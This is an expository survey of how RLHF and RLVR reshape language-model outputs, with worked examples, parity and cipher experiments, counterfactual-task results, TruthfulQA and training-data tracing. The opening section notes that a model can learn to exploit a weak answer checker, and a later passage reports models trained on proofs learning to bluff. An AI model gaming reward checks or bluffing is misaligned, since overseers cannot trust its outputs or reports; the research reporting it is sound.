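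A statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes RLHF and RLVR as different statistical problems. The hard part of RLHF is estimating what people want from noisy comparisons, while the hard part of RLVR is finding the rare responses that earn any reward. The survey adds that checkable rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. Lambert's textbook, also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a problem about a sum of primes. A short search pattern extracts the number from a marked box at the end of the response and compares it with the correct answer, 77. A response with bad reasoning still earns the full reward if it ends in 77, and a model can also learn to exploit a weak check.

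### Rewards as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, the reward supplies the likelihood, and the tuned model is the posterior. They define an imaginary event, that the text is "optimal", with probability $e^{r}$ for a text with reward $r$. This requires that no reward exceed zero, and they also set $\beta$ to 1. Neither assumption limits the result, because subtracting the same constant from every reward doesn't change the optimum, and one can divide the rewards by $\beta$ beforehand.

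For the raters in the example, subtracting 1 and dividing by 0.5 gives 0, −0.8 and −2, and the likelihoods are 1, 0.45 and 0.14. One could get the tuned distribution without any training by drawing answers from the base model and keeping each with probability 1 if it is the misconception, 0.45 if it is the truth and 0.14 if it is "I don't know", discarding the rest. The kept answers are split 80/18/2. Korbak and colleagues likewise list discarding unacceptable samples as a way to approximate the posterior.

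Korbak and colleagues also show that, without the penalty, the best distribution puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. In the example, the model would always give the misconception if the raters set the reward and always give the truth if the checker did. They call this distribution collapse and treat it as a flaw in the objective itself, since it would occur even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. A chat model shouldn't have only one reply to each request, and preference tuning does reduce variety in practice. From this collapse, they conclude that the KL penalty accounts for the success of RLHF and that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for tuning language models.

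The paper's argument is strongest for the tasks it focuses on, such as making a model less offensive while keeping it fluent and varied. It is weaker for arithmetic, where a model that always gives the right total has lost nothing most people care about. The paper grants that some tasks call for a single best output, but argues that a full distribution still lets people measure the model's uncertainty. It also acknowledges that its account does not explain some regularities in RLHF experiments, such as the reward rising roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

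### The fencing view, stated exactly

If the tuned model amounts to the base model plus a filter, the view that RLHF and RLVR only restrict the base model's outputs looks like a theorem. One version of it is. For any finite rewards and any $\beta>0$,

$$\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\pi^*(y\mid x)=0,$$

because multiplying zero by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives zero. An output outside the base model's support stays outside it.

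This theorem rules out almost nothing, because a standard network never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore call a question accessible to a model only if the model's chance of producing a verified answer exceeds a small threshold $\epsilon$. The fencing view then becomes the falsifiable claim that every question accessible to the tuned model was already accessible to the base model.

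The formula does not imply that claim, though it does limit how far a single output can rise. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then $Z(x)$ is at least 1, and so

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\le e^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.5$, tuning can make an answer at most 7.4 times as likely. The limit rises to about 22,000 times with $\beta=0.1$ and about 485 million times with $\beta=0.05$. If the base model gives the right answer to a problem once in a million attempts, the best model tuned with a checker gives it about seven times in a million at $\beta=0.5$, 2% of the time at $\beta=0.1$ and 99.8% of the time at $\beta=0.05$.

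Matching the last of these by filtering the base model's responses would require drawing about a million for each one kept. In practice, a model that needs a million attempts cannot solve the problem, so it would be odd to describe the tuned model as merely a restricted version of the base model. But the tuned distribution is still an exact reweighting of the old one. Much of the disagreement over the fencing view is about whether to call the result of such a reweighting "new".

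Training may never reach that optimum, though, because the algorithm learns only from responses the model writes. If a correct answer has a probability of one in a million, 8,192 attempts have a 0.8% chance of including it, and if none of them does, the algorithm has no success to reinforce. So even where the formula sets no limit, the base model can limit what training reaches by making some answers very unlikely to be sampled.

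The formula also assumes a penalty, but Wu and colleagues describe it as optional in RLVR, and many training runs leave it out. Without it, the best distribution depends only on the rewards, and the limit of $e^{1/\beta}$ disappears. Some runs keep a penalty but periodically replace the reference model with a more recent one, as in ProRL, a series of long training runs that Wu and colleagues examine. If each stage between replacements reached its optimum, it would multiply the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again. In the example with the checker and $\beta=0.5$, the right answer would go from 30% to 76% in the first stage and to 96% in the second. Five stages would have the same effect as one stage with $\beta=0.1$.

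A model trained without a penalty for moving away from its starting point can still stay close to it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. Common training algorithms also limit the size of each step.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them, so rewarding an answer to one question changes its answers to others. Lambert reports that the gains from RLVR carry over to questions, and some domains, that the training never included. This transfer could help with the sampling problem. Suppose a model solves easy problems 1% of the time and hard problems of the same kind once in a million attempts. Training on the easy ones could raise its success rate on the hard ones to one in a thousand, which would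 be high enough for training on the hard ones to begin producing correct answers to reward. The theorem neither guarantees this nor rules it out, because it doesn't account for how training on one question affects the answers to another.

### Why reward training can succeed where prediction stalls

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025, presented at ICLR 2026) works through an example, the parity task, in which one can follow every step. The input is a row of $d$ bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the answer is their product. All the training texts are correct, but some list the running product up to each bit after the input, while the rest give only the answer. For the input $-1,+1,-1$, a long text continues $-1,-1,+1$ and stops, while a short text continues $+1$ and stops.

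The long texts are easy to learn from, because each step only multiplies the previous result by one more bit. The short texts are very hard to learn from, because changing any single bit reverses the answer, and a network that has learned part of the rule does no better than one that has learned none of it. Researchers believe that learning parity in one step takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with $d$.

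Let $p$ be the share of long texts in the corpus. After next-token training, the network writes a long and correct solution with probability $p$ and a short guess with probability $1-p$. It is right $p+(1-p)/2$ of the time, or 62.5% for $p=0.25$. This very nearly minimizes the loss, since the network matches the proportions of long and short texts and its predictions are uncertain only for the part it could not learn.

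Always taking the most probable token, which people call greedy decoding, makes things worse. A long text begins with the first bit. A short text begins with the answer, which happens to equal the first bit half the time. The most probable first token is therefore the first bit. Once the network has written it, the probabilities of continuing and stopping are

$$\frac{2p}{1+p}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1-p}{1+p}.$$

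Continuing is more probable than stopping only if $p>1/3$. For $p=0.25$, the probability is 40% for continuing and 60% for stopping, so the network copies the first bit and stops, and its answer is correct only half the time. In the experiments, small transformers trained on 50-bit inputs with $p=0.25$ were still at chance after more than 12 million texts. Tsilivis and colleagues point out that a small transformer can represent parity, so the network was large enough but had too few examples. Next-token training did eventually succeed on inputs of only 11 or 12 bits.

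Reinforcement learning overcomes this by changing the proportions of long solutions and short guesses. In the simplest version, the network answers many inputs, a program discards the wrong answers, and the network trains on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss. Long solutions are always right and short guesses are right half the time, so discarding the wrong answers doubles the odds of a long solution in each round. For $p=0.25$, one round raises the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, a share of 40%. That is above one third, so greedy decoding switches to long, correct solutions. The switch would take six rounds if long solutions made up only 1% of the data, and 19 if they were one in a million.

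The doubling repeats only because the network doesn't memorise the answer to each input. If it were a table with a row for each input, every short answer left after the first round would be right, and the filter would have nothing to discard in later rounds. But the network is given new inputs each round. Its short answers to these are again right only half the time, while its tendency to write out the working carries over.

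With three reinforcement learning algorithms, greedy accuracy rose from chance to 100% after a small number of further examples, and responses grew from one token to 50. But one algorithm was unstable at a high sampling temperature with a reward that checked only the final answer, and starting reinforcement learning too early could produce long responses that were still wrong. The proofs cover a simpler model built from linear predictors, with a reward that checks the whole solution rather than only its last token.

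This experiment is consistent with the fencing view in one sense. Before any reward training, ten samples at $p=0.25$ would include a fully worked solution 94% of the time. (Counting right answers alone would tell us little, since ten coin tosses would nearly always produce a right answer.) *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), reviewing the dispute, notes that larger models often show the same pattern, with the base model catching up once it has enough attempts. But the tuned network hardly ever writes the short answer that made up three quarters of its training texts. Its outputs are now less typical of the corpus and more often correct.

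Tsilivis and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a GPT-2 network from scratch to multiply five-digit numbers, with working shown in a quarter of the examples. Greedy accuracy was close to zero after next-token training and rose to about 100% with reinforcement learning. With seven-digit numbers and working in only a tenth of the examples, the network never learned to use the working, so reinforcement learning had no such ability to strengthen. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained model from Meta, on school mathematics problems, 5% of which included working. Reinforcement learning quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model that had seen working for every problem. Accuracy then rose further, and the model produced solutions unlike those in the fine-tuning set. They suspect that the later gains came from its pretraining data, which is plausible, but the experiment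 does not test this.

In the parity task, the good method has a clear advantage because it is right twice as often as guessing. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that RLVR can go wrong when a poor method also earns rewards some of the time. Training strengthens the correct step if the base model picks it often enough, but otherwise it can strengthen the poor method and get stuck there. Honesty can also depend on the starting point. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), models trained on logic proofs either stayed honest or began to bluff, depending on the payoffs, and their success rate before reinforcement learning roughly predicted the payoffs at which this changed. Lambert writes that reinforcement learning for reasoning seems to have become workable only with leading models from about 2024 onwards, which is also consistent with the results depending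 on the starting model.

### Looking ahead one token at a time

A reward applies to a finished response, but the network still has to choose the first token before the rest exists. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, show what its next-token probabilities must be if whole responses are to follow the optimum $\pi^*$. An energy-based model gives each complete text a single score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. The optimum has this form, with $\log\pi_{\text{old}}+r/\beta$ as the score. By the chain rule one can convert it into next-token steps, and for a token $w$ after a context $s$ the result is

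$$\pi^*(w\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{old}}(w\mid s)\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid s,w\big],$$

where the average runs over all the ways in which the old model might finish the response after writing $w$.

Suppose that the misconception and the truth both begin with "The", and "I don't know" begins with "I". The base model starts with "The" 90% of the time, and then continues to the misconception two thirds of the time and to the truth one third of the time. With the checker and $\beta=0.5$, the average for "The" is therefore $\tfrac23\times1+\tfrac13\times7.4$, or about 3.1. The average for "I" is 1, so the probability of "The" rises to 97%. The checker doesn't reward the opening word itself, so the change comes entirely from what can follow it.

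An ideal next-token predictor looks ahead in the same sense before any reward training, because the 90% probability of "The" is a sum over every answer that begins with "The". Each answer is weighted by how often people wrote it, and reward training multiplies that weight by $e^{r/\beta}$. Blondel and colleagues use the ideal predictor's lookahead to reply to Bachmann and Nagarajan's work on star-shaped graphs, arguing that the fault lies in the difficulty of reaching the minimum of the next-token loss, not in the loss itself. Bachmann and Nagarajan reached a similar conclusion.

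The equivalence is exact only for a model that can store a separate score for every possible context. Computing the scores directly would take a number of steps that grows exponentially with response length, so a real network has to approximate them from the text so far. Blondel and colleagues prove that if every next-token score is within $\varepsilon$ of its ideal value, the KL divergence between the network's distribution and the ideal one is at most $2T\varepsilon$ for responses of up to $T$ tokens. With 200 tokens and errors of 0.01, the bound is 4 nats, which is large, although the actual divergence could be much smaller. Their experiments use tiny synthetic models for which they could compute the exact answer. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, in *Thinking into the Future*, object that next-token training makes a model commit to one token at each step without first exploring several continuations.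 Both positions can be right, because the ideal probabilities could exist even if the network lacks the computation per token to find them.

### Predicting without a true next token

On the Bayesian reading, an ideally tuned model is still a next-token predictor, but it predicts the text that would remain if somebody kept or discarded each of the base model's responses according to its reward. The tuned model's 97% probability for "The" is a forecast of that filtered text. It would be wrong as a forecast of the corpus, where the figure is 90%.

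The training procedure gives this reading some support. Tsilivis and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as guess and check, in which the model trains on its own guesses with a next-token loss weighted by reward. The calculation is much the same as in pretraining, except that the model wrote the text. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* that the model therefore has to continue from its own mistakes, which it doesn't do under teacher forcing.

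Any program that samples from probabilities is a perfect predictor of its own output, whether it prints random letters or only true theorems. Describing a tuned model as "predicting the next token" is therefore uninformative unless we specify which text it predicts. A base model predicts text that people wrote, but the text a tuned model predicts depends on the reward.

Jelassi and colleagues write that RLVR harms the calibration of a model's confidence, and the worked example shows how reward training can do so. At $\beta=0.1$, the model gives the truth a probability of more than 99.9% when trained with the checker, and gives the misconception 99.1% when trained on the raters' preferences. A 60/40 preference among raters is enough to make it nearly as confident in the misconception as the checker makes it in the truth.

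## Tests of outputs: when likely text and correct text differ

If a model is right only when the correct answer is also plausible, its accuracy should fall when the correct answer is implausible. Researchers test this by keeping the task the same and varying how probable the correct answer is as text. They favour tasks with a definite rule, such as decoding a cipher, because a program following the rule would do equally well on every item. If a model's accuracy still rises with the probability of the answer, something other than the rule is influencing its output.

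A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a set number of places further along the alphabet, returning to A after Z. With a shift of 13, "own" becomes "bja" and "owl" becomes "bjy". Counting back 13 places from each letter turns "bjy" back into "owl", whatever the rest of the sentence is about. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the enciphered form of "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" and its answer ended with "own" instead of "owl".

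Training a model to reason does not remove this tendency. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested a preview version of o1, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. The preview decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable.

### Why the likely answer wins

McCoy and colleagues explain such errors with Bayes' rule. For an enciphered text $c$ and a candidate answer $a$,

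$$P(a\mid c)\ \propto\ P(c\mid a)\,P(a).$$

The first factor is how well the candidate fits the cipher, and the second is how probable it is as text. For a solver that has mastered the cipher, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. A network that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives some wrong answers a first factor above zero, so the second can change the result. Suppose it treats "owl" as fitting "bjy" 50 times as well as "own" does, but "own" is 1,000 times as likely to follow "a bridge of their". Then "own" comes out 20 times as probable as "owl". McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network's behaviour should look as if it performed this calculation, not that it actually does so.

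To vary the probability of the answer, "Embers of Autoregression" started with 100 sentences from Global Voices, an online news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" Swapping in improbable words of the same length gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Shuffling all but the first and last words of that version gave "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When the cipher shifted each letter 13 places in the alphabet, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

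Odd sentences might be harder for some unrelated reason, so a drop in accuracy alone is weak evidence for the explanation. The "owl" sentence comes from a more specific test, in which McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar-looking word that made little sense there. If their explanation is right, the model should tend to err by writing a sensible word instead. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both wrote the sensible word more often than the correct one. For example, GPT-4 changed "beige" to "big" in "a very beige responsibility" and "otters" to "others" in a sentence about a plan to collaborate.

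When each letter is shifted by 13 places, encoding and decoding are the same operation, because two shifts of 13 make 26, the length of the alphabet. Yet GPT-4 got 51% of ordinary sentences right when decoding them into English and only 21% when encoding them from English into apparent nonsense.

When GPT-4 had barely learned a cipher, its wrong answers were less like the correct ones. With a shift of 10, its answers were typically about 68 single-character edits away from the correct sentence, compared with about 3 for a shift of 13, and many were famous lines. For example, it decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Other wrong answers were sentences few people would write. With a shift of 2, it decoded a sentence about a decision and the political climate as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the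 time," which is a more natural continuation of a prompt about ciphers than of other text.

These results show that GPT-4 favoured likely text, but also that it did more than produce likely text. Someone who knew all nine words of the shuffled sentence above, but not their order, would have a one in 5,040 chance of guessing the order of the middle seven. GPT-4 had only the enciphered letters and still reproduced 13% of such sentences exactly. A system that used the prompt only as a cue for plausible English would have scored close to zero.

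### Rare tasks and rare inputs

McCoy and colleagues also varied how often a task appears in ordinary text and how probable the input is. GPT-4's accuracy on some of their comparisons was as follows.

| What varied | Task | More probable version | Less probable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Decode a shift of 13 | 51% (ordinary sentences) | 13% (shuffled sentences) |
| Answer | Reverse the order of a list of words | 97% (result is an ordinary sentence) | 53% (result is a shuffled sentence) |
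| Task | Decode ordinary sentences | 82% (shift of 1) | 2% (shift of 2) |
| Task | Form a word from one letter of each word in a list | 76% (first letters) | 3% (second letters) |
| Task | Sort a list of words | 80% (alphabetical order) | 32% (reverse order) |
| Input | Encode with a shift of 13 | 21% (ordinary sentences) | 11% (shuffled sentences) |
| Input | Give a public figure's birthday | 99% (often mentioned online) | 23% (rarely mentioned) |

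Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in web text. A shift of 1 is the simplest illustration, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on each of these and below 3% on all 22 others. A person who could manage shifts of 1 and 3 would presumably manage 2, so GPT-4 does not seem to have been applying a general rule when it answered directly. Asking it to work step by step raised its decoding accuracy, but it still did better on the common shifts. GPT-4 did better on 1 and 3 than on 13, even though 13 is by far the most common shift in the web sample that McCoy and colleagues counted. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had different proportions.

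Sorting served as a control. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but descending numerical order only about 1.5 times as often as ascending. GPT-4 sorted numbers with 82% accuracy in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so sorting backwards is not difficult for it in general.

Input probability mattered less. It had a moderate effect on encoding with a shift of 13, but no statistically significant effect for GPT-4 on reversal, acronyms or Pig Latin, a word game that moves a word's opening consonants to its end and adds "ay". The birthday result is unsurprising, since birthdays are arbitrary facts that a model without a search tool must have memorized.

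The effect of rare tasks needs a different interpretation from the "owl" error. A network that has seen few examples of a task has had little practice at it, which affects any learner, whatever its training objective. Only the tests that vary the answer within one task measure a pull towards likely wording. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some items are harder for language models, not that the models are incapable of them. Both models tested had also been tuned after pretraining, which the analysis leaves aside, so the experiments show that the pull remained after tuning but not how much tuning changed it.

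### What changed with o1

The effect of task rarity shrank the most. GPT-4 correctly formed acronyms from second letters 3% of the time, while o1 did so 99.9% of the time and scored 100% with first letters. Across five kinds of task, o1 scored about the same on the common and rare versions. Because scores near 100% can hide a difference, McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When all the words to be sorted began with "i", o1 was substantially better at putting them in alphabetical order than in reverse order. In the cipher task, it did equally well with shifts of 13 and 12 when the answer was a likely sentence, but better with 13 when the answer was less likely.

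The effect of answer probability remained in all four tasks used to test o1, and for ciphers it was no smaller than for GPT-4. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the most likely sentences and 13% of the least likely, a gap of 38 percentage points. o1 was much more accurate on both, at 92% and 47%, but the gap was 45 points. The odds of decoding a sentence correctly were about 7 times as high for likely sentences as for unlikely ones with GPT-4, and about 13 times as high with o1.

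OpenAI did not let users read o1's reasoning, but it reported how many tokens the reasoning used. In all four tasks, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. It also used far more for the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, but about the same number for the rare and common versions of the other three. On acronyms, o1 was practically as accurate on the rare version as on the common one, so the extra tokens were the only sign that the rare version was less familiar.

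McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways in which a model that reasons could still favor likely text over correct text. The model writes its reasoning one token at a time, so likely text could displace correct text at any step. It may also compare several lines of reasoning and select one whose conclusion sounds right. They could not check either suggestion because o1's reasoning was hidden. They note that o1 had probably also had a great deal of next-token training, although OpenAI did not state this in its documentation.

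*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) includes an example of the first of these in visible text. GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. It described the method correctly but answered "ranker zlmqwe", while counting back three places gives "rakibo zlmqwe". It decoded the second nonsense word correctly but turned the first into an English word, much as "owl" became "own". This is only one example, but it shows that a model can describe a method correctly and still give an answer that doesn't follow it.

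McCoy and colleagues propose letting a model run Python code as one way to avoid the problem. A short program shifts letters the same way whatever they spell, so the model would only need to write the program correctly and copy its output.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Another group of tests changes a rule so that the familiar answer is wrong. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models this way after reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on a comparison set to 41.2% on problems with altered rules, and the 3-billion-parameter model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. One problem put addition and subtraction before multiplication and division, so that $2+3\times4$ is 20 instead of 14. The model still used the ordinary order.

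The paper concludes that models consistently recite what they have memorised when a new rule conflicts with it. "Consistently" is too strong for a model that still solved two problems in five. The paper also reports scores only for models that had already been through reinforcement learning, so the scores cannot show whether that training made the models more or less likely to follow a new rule.

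The best-known test of this kind predates reasoning models. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) altered 11 familiar tasks and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's PaLM-2 on them. One task was adding two-digit numbers in bases other than ten. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine. To add 27 and 35 in base 9, 7 + 5 makes twelve, which is one nine and three, so the last digit is 3 and the 1 carries. The left column is then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 63, where ordinary addition gives 62. GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on the base.

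| Prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| Step by step | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Step by step, after 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

To check that GPT-4 had understood the instruction, Wu and colleagues also asked it for the number that follows a given number in each base. It was right 90% of the time in base 9, so confusion about the base can't be the main cause of its mistakes. GPT-4 also did far better in base 8 than in base 9, even though numbers in base 8 are longer, so the length of the numbers doesn't explain its lower score in base 9. Familiarity explains the order of the scores better than difficulty does, since programmers often use bases 8 and 16, while 9 and 11 are rare.

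The pattern also appeared in programming. Python numbers the items in a list from 0. Wu and colleagues described a fictional language, ThonPy, that is identical except that it numbers them from 1. On 53 problems where this difference changed the outcome, GPT-4's success rate in one attempt fell from 82.5% in Python to 40.5% in ThonPy.

Next-token training does not inevitably cause these drops in accuracy. In a task about the positions of objects on a map, rotating the compass directions by 180 degrees reduced GPT-4's accuracy from 79% to 6% when it answered directly. PaLM-2, also a text predictor, went from 90% to 93% with the same change. Wu and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may explain why the models' results differed.

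Wu and colleagues do not conclude that the models merely recite, because scores under altered rules were mostly well above chance. Those scores also tended to rise and fall with scores under the ordinary rules, which suggests that the models use some of the same procedure for both. Adding the 16 worked examples to the prompt also raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%, even though those examples could not contain the answers to the thousand other sums.

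### Do people do worse too?

Most people would also add more slowly and make more mistakes in base 9, and we don't conclude from this that they cannot add. Wu and colleagues accept part of this reply. They expect people to do worse when time is short, but think people could apply the new rule correctly with enough time to work and revise. They did not test any people, so this is a hypothesis.

McCoy and colleagues did not test people, but they discuss earlier research suggesting that probability also influences how people interpret text. In a 2013 experiment by Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi, people who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. McCoy and colleagues think that people would probably also write "own" for "owl". They expect people to be less sensitive to probability than language models overall, and better at ignoring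 it in a task with a fixed rule.

People also prefer familiar answers, so that preference alone cannot show that a system lacks understanding. The human preference does less to explain a fall from 100% to 23.4% on two-digit sums, although the comparison should allow for GPT-4 having to answer at once. Most of the gap closed when GPT-4 received worked examples and room to write out its reasoning. o1's results on acronyms are closer still to what Wu and colleagues expect of people, since it was almost always right on the unfamiliar version but used more tokens.

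### Questions with a popular wrong answer

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), an early test of factual answers, has 817 questions on subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories. It uses questions where the likely answer is something that people wrongly believe. GPT-3's false answers included that cracking your knuckles a lot may lead to arthritis and that coughing can help stop a heart attack.

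The researchers gave the questions to several sizes of GPT-3, GPT-2 and two other families of models, and judged the answers by hand. The largest GPT-3, given a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, did best, with 58% of its answers true. A person who could use the internet, with a suggested limit of two minutes per question, answered 94% truthfully.

Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family. The smallest GPT-3's answer to what happens if you smash a mirror was "You smash a mirror." A larger version's answer was that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest version's was that you would have seven years of bad luck. We would expect this from the theory of next-token training, especially because the test used the most probable token at every step.

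However, some of the trend came from the scoring. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" and the smallest model's empty reply both passed. The best model's answers were both true and informative 21% of the time, compared with 87% for the person. Larger models gave more informative answers, so they had more opportunities to be wrong. But larger models also did worse in a multiple-choice version, where a model could not score better by being vague because the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to true and false answers.

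Lin and colleagues also deliberately chose questions that were unfavourable to GPT-3. They arrived at 437 of them by removing candidates that its largest version consistently answered correctly, so 58% is not an estimate of its accuracy on ordinary questions. They did not filter the questions against GPT-Neo/J, a separate family of models, yet its largest version was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When they changed one to three words in each question to produce ordinary trivia with the same form, larger models did better, so the difficulty came mainly from the misconceptions and not from the style of the questions.

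Lin and colleagues distinguish these errors from failures to learn. When they asked GPT-3 for 1241 × 123, it answered 14812. The correct product is 152,643, and the wrong answer is not a common misconception. They expected larger models to make fewer errors like this one but to repeat more misconceptions, and they recommended further training on truthful examples or human feedback instead of only making models larger.

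Early results supported that advice. Lin and colleagues later added scores for newer models, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback, and WebGPT, which could also use a web browser. The new methods improved the scores, though the best model still scored well below the person. The finding that larger models are less truthful therefore applies to a group of models from 2021 and earlier, mostly trained only to predict text, and cannot be assumed to hold for later chat models. A high score from a newer model would also be hard to interpret, because the questions and their reference answers have been public since 2021. If the model's training text includes those answers, the true answer may now be the likely one.

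## Tracing outputs to similar training text

A model's output can be similar to its training text, or to clusters of it, in several ways. It may copy a long string word for word, or share only short phrases with the corpus, as nearly all writing does. It may share no long string with any document but still be close to some of them in an embedding, a learned way of turning words or passages into lists of numbers so that those with similar uses get similar numbers. It may also follow the same procedure as a document about something else, as any two long divisions do.

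Whether an output's similarity to training text counts against its correctness depends on whether the model copied strings or applied a procedure it had learned. A model that could only copy strings would answer a new question correctly only by luck, but one that had learned procedures could use them to answer it properly and still produce text similar to its training text.

### Copied strings and short phrases

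An n-gram is a run of $n$ tokens. To measure copying, researchers count how many of the n-grams in a model's output never occur in its training data. If the training data were "hello" and "world" and each letter were a token, the output "lloyd" would have two old 2-grams, "ll" and "lo", and two new ones, "oy" and "yd".

Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, did this for Pythia, a family of open base models, and its entire training corpus of 334 billion tokens. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, generated 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each without a prompt. They compared these with Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the corpus was collected.

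| Length of run | New in Pythia's text | New in human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

Pythia copied ten-token runs from the corpus more often than people did, but 93% of its runs of that length did not appear there. Many of the copied passages were software licences and standard opening lines of code. One was a 64-token piece of the Apache licence that occurs about 45,000 times in the corpus, and licences should be copied exactly. At two tokens, the human text overlapped with the corpus slightly more than Pythia's did, so sharing short phrases with the corpus does not distinguish a model that merely repeats its training text from a person.

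The model copied more when it was set to favour likelier text. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of ten-token runs that were new fell from 93% to 71%, and at zero it was 69%. A wide beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and returns the most probable one, produced a document containing a 408-token run from the corpus. Larger models also copied more than smaller ones. These results don't measure accuracy, and Merrill and colleagues point out that the same word repeated four times would count as novel.

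### Rebuilding a text from web fragments

Pythia had no preference tuning. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after RLHF by measuring how much of their output could be rebuilt from fragments of other texts. For a chosen minimum length $L$, a word counts as new if no run of at least $L$ words containing it occurs in the reference corpus. If a twelve-word sentence has one eight-word run in common with the web and no other match, then at $L=5$ four of its twelve words are new. The paper's Creativity Index adds up the share of new words over a range of lengths, though it measures only how unusual the wording is.

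Lu and colleagues had the models continue passages from novels and compared the output with RedPajama, a collection of 900 million web documents. RLHF lowered the index by an average of 30.1% across GPT-3, Llama 2 and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. When they also counted close paraphrases, which they detected with word embeddings, the index fell by only 8.9%. They suspect that RLHF taught the models a style that people prefer, which would affect wording more than content.

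So the tuned models' text was easier to assemble from the web than the base models' text. RLHF can have this effect even though it rewards approval rather than resemblance to a corpus, because a tuned model can depart from the corpus's overall distribution by overusing some of its most common phrases. Pythia's text changed in the same direction at low temperature, without any tuning.

Lu and colleagues also come closest to testing the idea of clusters. They looked for the smallest set of web documents whose fragments, including paraphrases, would cover half the words in a text. This took an average of 13 documents for machine-written fiction and 41 for human fiction. The human writers were published authors, so the number might be different for ordinary people's prose. RedPajama also lacks the private data that companies such as OpenAI train on, which could make some models look more original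 than they are.

A model's output can resemble many passages of a kind of text without matching that kind of text as a whole. Ju, Blix and Williams (2025), in *Domain Regeneration*, gave tuned Llama and Mistral models the first 256 words of Wikipedia articles and had them write the rest. Llama 2's articles had about twice as many sentences as the originals, and their reading difficulty varied less. An ideal predictor of Wikipedia would have matched the originals on both measures. They tested only tuned models, so the experiment doesn't show whether tuning caused the mismatch.

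### Matches in the post-training data

A web corpus does not include the examples that developers use after pretraining. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches these examples along with the pretraining data. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, it covers 4.6 trillion tokens, including 1.7 million documents from instruction tuning, preference tuning and RLVR.

The tool sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the tool can find them without reading the whole corpus. From each point in a response, it looks for the longest run of text that appears verbatim in the data. It keeps the runs that are longest and contain the rarest words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how well they match the conversation. Tracing an average response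 takes about four and a half seconds.

OLMo's statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair traces to web pages with the same words. The line "I'm going on an adventure" in a Tolkien-style story traces to fan fiction about hobbits. OLMo also solved a combinatorics problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and one line of its working appears verbatim in the post-training data:

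$$\binom{10}{4}=\frac{10!}{4!\,(10-4)!}=210.$$

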